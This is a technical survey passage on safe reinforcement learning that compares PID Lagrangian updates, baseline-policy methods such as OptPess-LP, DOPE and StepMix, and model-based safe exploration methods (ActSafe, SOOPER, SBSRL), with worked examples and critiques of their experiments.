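A PID multiplier has many settings. In OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, they include three gains, a delay for the derivative, two smoothing factors, a cap on the penalty and the starting multiplier. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark that succeeded Safety Gym, warns that too much proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate, which is the problem PID control is meant to solve, and that too much derivative gain makes it oversensitive to noise.

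The integral term can also grow too fast when the limit is tight and the first policy is very unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the running total with a weighted average that gives older violations less weight. This prevents the build-up but brings back a bias. Once the policy settles, the average equals the current violation, so the multiplier can stay above zero only if the policy keeps breaking the limit. With the gains in the drone example, holding the multiplier at 0.6 would take a constant violation of $0.6/2.5 = 0.24$.

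Fast adjustment is more clearly useful when the multiplier starts at the wrong value. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024), the policy first learns from recorded data, which don't reveal the right multiplier for it. Once online learning begins, a PID-style controller quickly corrects the multiplier.

### Later tests and successors

Other researchers have had mixed results with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, PID control reduced the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the 99th percentile, which could matter more for a physical machine, rose from 64 to 83.

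*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, covering eight tasks with ten seeds each, in which neither the ordinary multiplier nor PID control was consistently better. With a cost limit of 10, the ordinary multiplier kept the average final cost within the limit on all four navigation tasks, while PID control did so on one. With a limit of 25, the ordinary multiplier succeeded on one of the four and PID control on three. These costs are averaged over the last 5% of training and across all seeds, so they don't show how much individual runs were still oscillating.

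The gains also limit what the comparison can show. Spoor and colleagues set both $K_P$ and $K_I$ to 0.0001 and $K_D$ to zero. Equal proportional and integral gains give the one-sided optimistic update, which has almost no damping in the $xy$ game. Stooke and colleagues removed the oscillation in a Doggo task with a proportional gain 100 times the integral gain.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends PID control in two ways. The controller estimates and compensates for changes in cost that the multiplier didn't cause. It also starts with a target near the current cost and lowers it smoothly to the real limit, which avoids an abrupt early correction but allows violations at the start by design.

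On a simulated racing-car task, PPO violated the constraint for 81% of training with the ordinary multiplier, 72% with PID control and 47% with the new controller. With DDPG, another learning algorithm, the figures were 71%, 72% and 68%, so the benefit depends on the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as robust to its settings. Every setting they tried beat the PID baseline, but changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%. All their tests were in simulation.

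Newer methods also move away from PID control. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that PID control adds settings, lacks theoretical guarantees and often does no better than the ordinary multiplier update. It instead uses an augmented Lagrangian for problems where every state has its own multiplier. PID control remains a standard baseline, including in *CSPO*. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still describes oscillation near the cost limit as common with ordinary multiplier updates, and lists PID control and regularisation among the current remedies.

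Theory for optimistic gradients has advanced further, though partly outside control. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) study how to train language models to be helpful within safety limits. They prove that the latest policy converges to the best one if each update is exact. For a policy with a limited set of parameters, such as a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the best policy. The size of that neighbourhood depends on estimation error and on how well the network can represent the best policy. Their problem includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model and has no sequence of physical states, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a robot. Neither this guarantee nor ReLOAD's limits the violation in each episode before the policy converges.

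## Holding every episode within the limit with pessimism and a safe baseline

Damping makes the swings die out, but only after some unsafe episodes. To satisfy $V_c(\pi_k) \le d$ from the first episode on, a learner can run only policies that stay within the limit under the pessimistic cost $\bar c_k = \hat c_k + w_k$. Pessimism alone would favour familiar actions, so the learner is also optimistic about reward and picks, among the policies that pass the cost test, the one whose reward could be highest.

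### Why the first policy has to come from outside

Before any data arrive, no policy passes the test, not even a harmless one. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and an untried action has a width of 1, every policy has a pessimistic cost of at least $H$, the worst possible total.

Like OptAug-CMDP, the learner therefore starts with a policy that people already know to keep cost below the limit, called a safe baseline policy, $\pi_b$. The important quantity is the baseline's margin,

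$$\xi_b = d - V_c(\pi_b),$$

which is at most the Slater gap $\xi$. The learner can't simply run the baseline until the model is accurate. As Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOPE*, such a policy usually doesn't explore all the states and actions.

### OptPess-LP

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, introduced an algorithm called OptPess-LP. Before each episode it does the following:

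1. Estimate rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all the data so far, and compute a pessimistic cost for every action.
2. Compute the baseline's pessimistic cost in the estimated model. If this is at or above the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the limit, run the baseline.
3. Otherwise, solve a linear program for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most $d$, and run that policy.

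Suppose each episode has one step, the baseline has a cost of 0.2 and the limit is 0.3, so the midpoint between them is 0.25. If the estimate is exact and the width after $n$ trials is $1/\sqrt{n}$, the baseline has to run for about 400 episodes. Raising the baseline cost to 0.25 would halve the margin and move the midpoint to 0.275, and the baseline would then have to run four times as long, for about 1,600 episodes.

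The handover can be gradual. After 400 episodes the baseline's pessimistic cost is 0.25, while an untried action has a pessimistic cost of at least 1. The linear program can therefore assign such an action a probability of at most $(0.3-0.25)/(1-0.25)$, or one in 15. The policy can shift more abruptly between actions that the baseline has already tried often.

OptPess-LP keeps every episode within the limit with high probability, and its regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$. The version described here needs to know the baseline's cost, but Liu and colleagues also show how to relax this requirement.

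If nobody knows a safe policy, the guarantees are weaker. A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues needs to know only the cost of some safe policy. It is a primal-dual method that tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$. Its total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, but this bound covers only the weak total. Zuo and colleagues, who limit the cost of each step, don't require a known safe policy either, but they allow violations during exploration.

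### The bonus that restores exploration

The usual argument that optimistic algorithms learn efficiently depends on the best policy $\pi^*$ always being among the planner's options. A pessimistic cost test may rule out $\pi^*$ as unsafe, particularly since its true cost is often exactly at the limit.

A mixture of $\pi^*$ and the baseline solves the problem. Suppose the learner knows the baseline's cost exactly, and let $w$ be the total width along $\pi^*$. The pessimistic cost of $\pi^*$ is then at most $d + 2w$. A mixture that runs $\pi^*$ with probability $\alpha$ passes the test if

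$$(1-\alpha)(d - \xi_b) + \alpha(d + 2w) \le d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1-\alpha \ge \frac{2\alpha w}{\xi_b}.$$

Compared with $\pi^*$, the mixture loses at most $(1-\alpha)H$ in reward. At the largest permitted $\alpha$, this is $\frac{2H}{\xi_b}\,\alpha w$. The mixture's width is $\alpha w$, so an extra reward bonus of $2H/\xi_b$ per unit of width makes up for the loss. The mixture's estimated reward, including the bonus, is then at least the reward of $\pi^*$, and the usual argument works again.

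The bonus therefore has to grow as the baseline's margin shrinks. With $H = 1$ and a margin of 0.1, the total bonus is 21 widths instead of the usual one. An action with a width of 0.05 then gets a bonus of 1.05, which is more than the range of possible rewards.

### DOPE

OptPess-LP can be too cautious in practice. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, it kept using the baseline for long periods. Their own algorithm is DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration).

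DOPE runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, $K_0$, and then solves an optimistic-pessimistic program before every episode. This program can also choose the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, as OptCMDP's does. The reward bonus is $3H/\xi_b$ times the width of the reward estimate, plus a similar term for transitions. Ignoring constants and logarithms,

$$K_0 \approx \frac{S^2AH^4}{\xi_b^2}.$$

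Choosing a favourable model could make an unsafe policy look safe, so the pessimistic cost includes a penalty for uncertain transitions. The penalty is at least as large as the difference in cost between the chosen model and the real system:

$$V_c(\pi_k) \;\le\; \text{cost in the chosen model} + \text{penalty} \;\le\; d.$$

The first inequality holds in all episodes at once with high probability, and the program enforces the second.

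### DOPE against OptCMDP

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptCMDP and OptPess-LP on three small simulated problems, with 20 runs each:

- **Three states in a circle.** In each of six steps, the system moves to the next state or stays. Staying has a cost of 1 and earns a reward equal to the state's number, and the limit is 3. (The original description calls this number a cost to minimise, but then always moving would be best and the limit wouldn't matter.)
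- **Video streaming.** A buffer holds up to 20 packets, and the learner tries to keep it from running empty. A fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 and a slow one with probability 0.1. The learner may use the fast service five times in ten steps, on average.
- **Stock control.** A shop that can store six items orders goods over seven days, with a limit on expected purchase and storage costs.

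OptCMDP broke the limit in all three problems, while DOPE and OptPess-LP never did. OptCMDP had lower regret than DOPE on the streaming and stock problems because it could explore unsafe policies. OptPess-LP had high regret on all three problems.

The researchers obtained the baselines by solving the same problems with a much stricter limit. This was 20% of the real limit according to the main text, although the appendix gives 10% in some cases. At 20%, the formula for $K_0$ gives about 4,000 episodes on the circle and 550,000 on the streaming problem, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

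The plots clearly show the switch away from the baseline, because regret rises in a straight line while the baseline runs and then bends towards a square-root curve. In the stock problem, the bend comes after $K_0$ episodes. $K_0$ is fixed in advance, so every run switches at the same episode and averaging doesn't blur the bend. On the circle, the best safe policy stays three times in state 3. Moving to it from a baseline with an expected cost of 0.6 can, in the long run, raise expected cost to 3 and reward from at most 1.8 to 9, but the plots don't show how much of this rise happens in one jump.

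Later jumps are invisible, because cumulative regret smooths them out and the violation curve stays at zero for any cost within the limit.

### Blending the baseline with a bolder policy

Suppose the baseline has a cost of 0.2, a candidate policy has an upper cost estimate of 0.5 and the limit is 0.3. The largest safe weight $\rho$ on the candidate satisfies

$$0.2(1-\rho) + 0.5\rho = 0.3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = \frac{0.3-0.2}{0.5-0.2} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

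The next table compares blending against a rule that runs the baseline until the candidate is certainly safe and then switches to it completely. The baseline earns a reward of 0.4 and the candidate earns 0.7.

| Candidate's upper cost estimate | Weight on candidate | Reward with blending | Reward with switching |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
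| 0.30 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Blending turns one jump of 0.3 into several smaller ones and produces the data that bring the upper estimate down. Under the switching rule, the learner never tries the candidate's new actions, so that estimate may stay at 0.5 forever.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents StepMix, an algorithm that blends policies in this way. It covers the special case in which low reward is itself the danger, so the cost at each step is one minus the reward. The limit then sets how much worse than the baseline an episode may be.

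One can't safely blend any two policies at every step. If one policy passes a pillar on the left and the other on the right, a learner that picks between them at each step may steer left, then right, and hit the pillar. StepMix avoids this by building a ladder of $H+1$ candidates. The first follows the baseline for the whole episode, the next switches to the optimistic policy for the last step, the next for the last two steps, and so on. StepMix finds the boldest candidate that passes the pessimistic test and blends it with the next bolder one. The two differ at only one step, so the cost of the blend is exactly the weighted average of their costs. With $U$ for the upper cost estimates, the weight on the bolder candidate is

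$$\rho = \frac{d - U_{\text{safer}}}{U_{\text{bolder}} - U_{\text{safer}}}.$$

If the fully optimistic policy passes the test, StepMix runs it unblended. If no candidate passes, it runs the baseline.

A related algorithm, EpsMix, randomly picks either the baseline or the optimistic policy before each episode and runs it for the whole episode. With the numbers above, it would pick the optimistic policy in a third of episodes. As with any mixture policy, the limit applies only to the expected cost before the draw, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the selected policy may break it. The jump between policies is as large as with outright switching, and it can happen repeatedly.

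Older methods for conservative exploration have a similar pattern without the randomness. They run the baseline for several episodes to build up a safety budget, then use it to explore. Two baseline episodes at 0.2 would allow one at 0.5, so every third episode would break the limit.

In simulation, Li and colleagues plotted the expected reward of each episode, which is more informative than cumulative regret, although they averaged ten runs. For EpsMix, the expected reward is taken before the draw. On random problems with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix and EpsMix first stayed at the baseline's reward and then approached the best policy without breaking the limit. An unconstrained algorithm broke it in early episodes. On a smaller problem, DOPE left the baseline first but had much higher regret than StepMix, and OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

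Li and colleagues also replaced the known baseline with one learned from recorded episodes. Performance changed little with 5,000 or 8,000 episodes. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the recorded policy's margin.

### Overriding exploration within an episode

A baseline can also take over in the middle of an episode. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use this approach to limit how much reward each episode may give up for exploration. Their baseline improves as data arrive, so the standard rises during learning. If $\bar\pi_k$ is the current baseline, an action's shortfall is the expected reward lost by taking it and then following $\bar\pi_k$, compared with following $\bar\pi_k$ straight away. The sum of these shortfalls must stay within a budget $b$ at every step:

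$$\sum_{j=1}^{h} \big[V^{\bar\pi_k}_j(s_j) - Q^{\bar\pi_k}_j(s_j,a_j)\big]_+ \le b.$$

Only losses count, so a good action later in the episode can't make up for an earlier bad one. An optimistic policy explores until the estimated sum of shortfalls exceeds $b/2$, and then the baseline takes over. With a budget of $b = 1$, estimated shortfalls of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 would trigger the switch after the third step, when the total reaches 0.7.

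If exploration always began at the start of an episode, the learner would rarely explore states that come up only later. The algorithm therefore records the state in which the baseline took over. In the next episode, the baseline runs until it reaches that state, and exploration resumes from there. The algorithm joins the exploratory parts of these episodes into one full exploratory episode.

The guarantee needs two strong assumptions. No single action may use more than half the budget, so the guarantee doesn't cover a drone that one wrong command can send into a wall. Every policy must also reach every state within $H/2$ steps on average. The override can introduce up to two policy changes within an episode, and because the state carries over, the dangers of switched systems apply here too.

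Xu and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of sepsis treatment built from hospital records. Each episode simulated one patient's treatment over 20 steps, with 750 possible health states and 25 combinations of drug doses. The reward depended on whether the patient survived. After a warm start with 500 recorded episodes, each algorithm treated 50,000 simulated patients, and the results were averages over at least four runs.

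The method met its constraint "most of the time", while an ordinary optimistic algorithm and an older conservative one violated it much more often. Its regret levelled off at a similar rate to theirs. The remaining violations suggest that the theorem's guarantee did not fully hold in this simulation, which may not satisfy the two assumptions. For patients, a limit on each episode is still clearly better than a limit over the whole run.

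### Tighter bounds and fewer baseline episodes

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduced DOPE's pessimism. DOPE's penalty for uncertain transitions assumes that the expected future cost could be as large as $H$ at every step. But this cost can't vary that much at every step of the same episode, so its variances add up to at most about $H^2$ over an episode, not the $H^3$ that DOPE's assumption implies. The main part of the penalty then needs a factor of $8\sqrt{H}$ instead of $2H$. For 30-step episodes, this is 44 instead of 60, but the new factor is larger for episodes of fewer than 16 steps.

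Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in DOPE's proof that the program always has a solution after $K_0$ episodes. The proof needs a penalty that never increases, but DOPE's penalty depends on the observed variance of transitions, so a surprising observation can increase it. A slightly larger penalty fixes this without changing the order of the regret.

The table compares the bounds for 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a baseline margin of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. A regret bound is informative only once it is below $HK$, the worst possible total regret.

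| Algorithm | Order of regret | Episodes until informative | Violation |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| OptCMDP | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | 40,000 | Grows like $\sqrt{K}$ |
| OptPess-LP | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\xi_b$ | 40 million | None |
| DOPE | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\xi_b$ | 4 million | None |
| DOPE+ (Yu and colleagues) | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\xi_b$ | 400,000 | None |

DOPE+ also shortens the theoretical baseline phase by a factor of $H$. On a 30-step version of the three-state problem, it had lower regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, averaged over five runs, and neither algorithm broke the limit.

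All these algorithms solve linear programs that grow with the number of states. Kitamura and colleagues instead describe large state spaces with a fixed number of features, $m$, and don't use a linear program. Before each episode, their algorithm searches for the smallest weight on safety at which the policy passes the pessimistic test. It runs the baseline only if even the largest permitted weight fails. This happens at most about

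$$\frac{m^3H^4}{\xi_b^2}\,\ln K$$

times. Going from a thousand to a million episodes only doubles this number. But with 5 features, 10 steps and a margin of 1, the factor in front of the logarithm is already 1.25 million.

The weight on safety resembles a Lagrange multiplier but doesn't accumulate past violations, so it avoids that cause of cycling. This doesn't guarantee smooth behaviour, because the proof only bounds the change in the policy's pessimistic cost by about $(KH)^H$ times the change in the weight. For 1,000 episodes of 10 steps, that factor is $10^{40}$.

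### What the margin costs, and what can still swing

A small margin makes the baseline phase longer and the regret bound larger. Kitamura and colleagues note that all the safe algorithms they review, including their own, have regret of order $\sqrt{K}/\xi_b$, and that nobody knows whether the factor $1/\xi_b$ is avoidable. StepMix avoids this factor in the leading term, but only because reward and safety coincide in its setting, so the best policy is also the safest and the limit eventually stops mattering.

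The most cautious baseline is not always best, because it tends to earn less reward while it runs. In Bura and colleagues' tests, less cautious baselines led to slightly lower regret, even though the formula for $K_0$ gives them a longer baseline phase. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) instead includes a search for a new safe baseline. During the search, the algorithm mixes each exploring policy with the initial baseline just enough to satisfy all the constraints in every episode. A policy that already passes the pessimistic test runs without the baseline.

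A small margin can also make behaviour less steady. Suppose two policies are both certainly safe under a cost limit of 0.3. One has a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25, and the other has a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.05. With an ordinary bonus of one width, the planner stops returning to the worse policy after about 25 trials. With a margin of 0.1, the bonus is 21 widths, and the planner can keep returning to the worse policy until it has tried it about 11,000 times. With a margin of 0.05, this rises to about 42,000. Each return changes the expected cost and the expected reward by 0.2, while the strong violation stays at zero.

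## Safe exploration with learned dynamics models on robots

The algorithms for small finite problems measure uncertainty by counting visits to each state. A real drone never returns to exactly the same position, speed and tilt, so almost every count would stay at zero. Methods for robots instead learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action and estimates how far off that prediction might be.

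### From visit counts to a learned model

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that makes predictions from similar past situations. A function called a kernel rates the similarity of two situations, for example from 1 for identical ones to nearly 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the learner has tried an action in one state $n$ times, and that the noise in each observation is as large as the initial uncertainty, which is 1. In a situation with similarity $\rho$ to that one, the remaining uncertainty is

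$$\sigma = \sqrt{1 - \rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+1}}.$$

For the same situation ($\rho = 1$), this is about 0.2 after 25 trials, as with visit counts. For a similar situation that the learner has never tried ($\rho = 0.9$), it is 0.47. The learner can therefore judge a new action partly from similar actions it has tried, if the kernel measures similarity correctly.

The computing time of a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so twice as much data takes eight times as long to process. For large problems, engineers therefore use an ensemble of neural networks, like the one in the cooling controller, and take the spread of the networks' predictions as $\sigma$.

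The pessimistic cost of an action becomes

$$\bar c_k(s,a) = c(s,a) + \nu\,\sigma_k(s,a).$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is uncertainty about the next state. An error in that state can affect every later cost, so the weight $\nu$ may have to be large. In the theory of Wendl and colleagues, a cost $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, and $\nu$ is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 999 for $\gamma = 0.999$.

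### How far a bonus moves the policy

Let $\hat V_r(\pi)$ be the predicted reward of policy $\pi$, and $\Sigma_k(\pi)$ the total uncertainty it would meet in an episode. With an exploration bonus of weight $\beta$, the planner maximises $\hat V_r(\pi) + \beta\,\Sigma_k(\pi)$. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest predicted reward, the chosen policy $\pi_k$ satisfies

$$\hat V_r(\hat\pi) - \hat V_r(\pi_k) \le \beta\,\big(\Sigma_k(\pi_k) - \Sigma_k(\hat\pi)\big).$$

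The bonus weight $\beta$ therefore limits how much predicted reward the planner gives up for information. The limit tightens as the uncertainty shrinks.

Suppose a drone can choose between three routes that all pass the safety test:

| Route | Predicted reward | Total uncertainty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar | 10 | 1 |
| Detour | 9 | 2 |
| Unknown | 6 | 8 |

With a small bonus weight, the planner takes the familiar route. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.57, it switches directly to the unknown route, because no value of $\beta$ makes the detour the best choice. With $\beta = 1$, it switches back once the unknown route's uncertainty falls below 5, and the predicted reward jumps from 6 to 10. The three methods below differ mainly in how they make this choice.

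### ActSafe: explore first, then pursue reward

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) ignores reward at first, so it would start with the unknown route. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from a set of policies that people already know to be safe.
2. Fit a model to the data, and find the policies that stay within the cost limit under every plausible version of that model.
3. Run the one with the highest total uncertainty, and add the new data.
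4. After a fixed number of episodes, stop exploring and maximise reward among the policies that pass the safety test.

The third step expands the safe set. Better data lower the worst-case cost of policies near its edge, so more policies pass the test. A learner that maximized only reward might never collect the data needed to show that the best policy is safe.

With a Gaussian process, As and colleagues prove that every episode is safe with high probability and that the final policy is nearly the best one reachable through such expansions. The exploration phase needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $H^6/\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the episode length, so doubling the episode length makes the phase about 64 times as long. Reward can be arbitrarily poor during this phase.

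The first tests used the Gaussian process version of ActSafe on a simulated pendulum and a cart that balances a pole, with ten exploration episodes. ActSafe incurred no safety costs during exploration. OPAX, an exploration method with no safety constraint, and a version of ActSafe without pessimism both broke the limits. ActSafe's pessimism led to a lower final reward.

A larger test used an ensemble and camera images to control a simulated robot on three Safety Gym tasks, with ten runs per task. Each learner had 200,000 steps (200 episodes) to collect data before the safety requirement applied. Once it applied, ActSafe had much smaller violations than three other methods, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. In harder versions of the tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe broke the limit once.

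The method of enforcing the limit mattered too. ActSafe uses a log barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the predicted cost approaches the limit. When As and colleagues replaced it with an augmented Lagrangian, the learner failed to stay within the limit throughout training, even with the same initial data.

The main learning curves show the mean and standard error over the ten runs, and each cost estimate is an average over 50 episodes. As in the DOPE plots, the planned switch stays visible in the average, but other swings could cancel out. All the experiments were in simulation.

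### SOOPER: hand over to a cautious policy

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, pursues reward from the first episode. Its safe baseline, called the prior policy, comes from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, it checks whether

$$\text{cost so far} + \text{pessimistic cost of the action and then the prior policy} < d.$$

If so, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action instead.

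Suppose the cost limit for an episode is 10 and a drone has incurred a cost of 4. If taking its next action and then following the prior policy could add at most 5, the total would be at most 9, so the action is allowed. One step later, the drone's cost is 5, and the next proposed action followed by the prior policy could add up to 6. The total could reach 11, so the prior policy takes over. This rule resembles the override of Xu and colleagues, but it is based on the cost of the episode instead of the reward lost to exploration.

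The handover to the prior policy can make episodes differ even when the learned policy stays the same. A gust might trigger the prior policy in one episode but not in the next, so the drone may take quite different routes. An engineer who doesn't record the handovers could mistake the difference for a change in the learned policy.

Between real episodes, SOOPER improves its policy in the learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would still earn. If that estimate is 5 and a safe alternative would earn 8, the learner gets more reward by avoiding the handover. On the cart-pole and race car tasks, ending simulated episodes early reduced costs over the course of training and made handovers to the prior policy rarer. Costs stayed high when episodes were not ended early.

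In the main simulation test, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies with slightly wrong physics, then continued learning with the correct physics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR (which also uses a backup policy), CRPO (a standard method for constrained problems), and a primal-dual method on five tasks, with five runs for each. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks and matched or exceeded the reward of every baseline that was also safe.

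The paper reports the largest cost recorded during training, which keeps low costs from offsetting high ones across training. But each recorded cost is an average over 128 episodes, so episodes can still offset each other within it, and the maximum doesn't show how much costs vary below the limit.

The first hardware experiment used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and the safety cost of a collision increased with its speed. Starting from a policy trained in simulation, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and kept the reported cost within the limit throughout. In a second experiment, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and SOOPER again improved it without exceeding the cost limit.

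Both experiments had five runs, and the published curves show only the mean and standard error, which could hide an unsafe run. If the limit were 10 and the five runs had costs of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 15, the mean would be 6.2 and the upper edge of the error band 8.4. The curves support the claim that the average cost was safe, but they don't show how much each car's behaviour changed from one episode to the next.

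### Too little and too much optimism

Wendl and colleagues also varied the size of SOOPER's exploration bonus on the cart-pole task. Average regret was lowest at an intermediate value. With a small bonus, the learner explored too little to expand the set of policies it could safely run. With a large one, it spent too many episodes collecting information and earned less reward during learning.

The choice of exploration bonus mattered less in longer runs, because the performance lost to early exploration was spread over more episodes. A robot that will run for only 50 episodes may therefore need a smaller bonus than one that will run for thousands. In theory, the bonus doesn't affect safety, since the handover test applies to whatever policy the planner produces.

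The test measured regret, not jumps between policies. The three-route example suggests that a larger bonus can prolong exploration and delay the switch back to a rewarding policy, but someone would have to plot individual runs to see whether this happened on the cart-pole.

In a separate experiment, higher values of the pessimism weight $\nu$ consistently kept the cost within the limit, while lower values gave more reward. An engineer therefore has two settings to choose, and only $\nu$ directly controls how cautious the safety test is.

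### Sampling-Based Safe RL: explore only when necessary

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the bonus with a minimum amount of information. Their algorithm, SBSRL, does the following:

1. Draw $M$ complete models of the system from the Gaussian process. As data arrive, adjust each one to stay within the confidence intervals.
2. Consider only policies whose cost is below the limit, by a small margin, in every one of the $M$ models.
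3. Among these, run the policy with the highest predicted reward whose total uncertainty is at least a set threshold.
4. If no safe policy reaches the threshold, stop exploring and choose the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

The greedy policy, which has the highest predicted reward, often passes through enough uncertain situations already, so the threshold changes nothing. With a threshold of 1.5 in the three-route example, the drone would take the detour and give up only 1 unit of reward. But this rule can cause jumps too. Once the uncertainty of the detour falls below 1.5, the drone must take the unknown route, and the predicted reward drops from 9 to 6. When that route has also become familiar, the algorithm drops the requirement and the reward jumps to 10.

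The safety guarantee depends on at least one sampled model being close to the real system. If each sample has probability $p$ of being close enough, the chance that all $M$ miss is $(1-p)^M$. Keeping that chance to 5% takes 29 samples when $p = 0.1$. But a cart-pole's state has four numbers. If each has an independent 10% chance of a close match, $p$ is 0.0001 and the learner needs about 30,000 samples.

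Vignola and colleagues found 30 samples sufficient in their Gaussian process experiments. Their main tests on the pendulum and cart-pole also used a faster sampling method that their theorem doesn't cover. In five runs per task, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode, while a version that enforced the limit only on the average model exceeded it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe with three or five initial episodes of pure exploration.

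In one comparison of sampling methods, the average violation hid a difference between runs. A variant that drew new models before every episode had a mean violation of 0.0057 on the cart-pole, with a standard deviation of 0.0127 across five runs. Since violations can't be negative, these figures imply, up to rounding, that four runs had no violation and one had a violation of about 0.03. The version that kept the same samples throughout had no violations.

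The neural-network version uses an ensemble of five networks and requires each network's predicted cost to be within the limit. Vignola and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. For each task, they trained five starting policies on recorded data and ran online learning five times from each, for 25 runs in total. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER. The plots show the range that contains 95% of the runs, but not the individual runs. This range is more useful for safety than a standard error because it doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows.

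On a real race car like the one in the SOOPER experiments, SBSRL learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs, starting from 25,000 recorded steps of safe but mediocre driving. The cost limit allowed light contact with the tyres but not hard collisions. SBSRL improved the reward and kept the reported cost within the limit, while a version that used the networks' average prediction had higher costs. As in the SOOPER experiments, the curves show the mean and standard error. The experiments did not compare SBSRL with SOOPER on the real car.

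### What survives the move to neural networks

The proofs for all three methods rely on confidence intervals that contain the true dynamics with high probability. A Gaussian process provides such intervals if the kernel suits the system and the engineer knows a bound on how complex the dynamics can be. An ensemble offers no such guarantee. Its five networks may agree on a wrong prediction, especially far from the training data, and the planner would then treat the prediction for a dangerous action as reliable.

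Part of the safety argument still holds if SOOPER's pessimistic cost really is an upper bound. Handing over in time then keeps the expected cost within the limit, whatever kind of model produced the estimate. Experiments can make this condition plausible but can't establish it for situations the robot has not met. The bounds on learning time don't carry over to neural networks, because they depend on how quickly a Gaussian process's uncertainty shrinks. Vignola and colleagues state that their neural-network version is a heuristic and that the theorems don't cover it.

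Their neural-network version also enforces the limit with an augmented Lagrangian, the technique that failed in the ActSafe test. It worked well in their experiments, which did not use camera images, so its reliability seems to depend on the task or the rest of the algorithm.

Each method also needs some knowledge of what is safe before it starts:

| Method | Prior knowledge in the theory | Starting point with neural networks | Runs on a real robot |
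|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | A set of safe policies | 200,000 steps with no safety requirement, or a simulator | None |
| SOOPER | A policy that is safe under every plausible initial model | A cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data | Five in each of two experiments |
| SBSRL | At least one policy with a safety margin under every plausible initial model | Recorded data | Three |

ActSafe's initial data collection would be hard to justify on a machine that can damage itself, unless someone supervises it closely. SOOPER and SBSRL start from more realistic knowledge, but the hardware evidence for their safety comes from 13 runs on one kind of small car. All three methods come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, so tests by other groups would be very useful.

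All three assume that someone resets the robot before each episode. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption by requiring every plan to end in a known safe region under every plausible model.

### When the system itself drifts

So far, the best policy has stayed the same throughout learning. If a drone's rotors wear or its battery weakens, some change between episodes is desirable. Let $V_c^k(\pi)$ be the expected cost of a policy on the system as it is in episode $k$. The change in cost from one episode to the next then has two parts:

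$$\underbrace{V_c^{k+1}(\pi_{k+1}) - V_c^{k+1}(\pi_k)}_{\text{new policy}} + \underbrace{V_c^{k+1}(\pi_k) - V_c^k(\pi_k)}_{\text{drift}}.$$

Suppose the cost limit is 10, and wear would raise the old policy's cost from 8 to 12. If the new policy's cost is 9 under the same wear, the cost still rises by 1, but keeping the old policy would have been unsafe.

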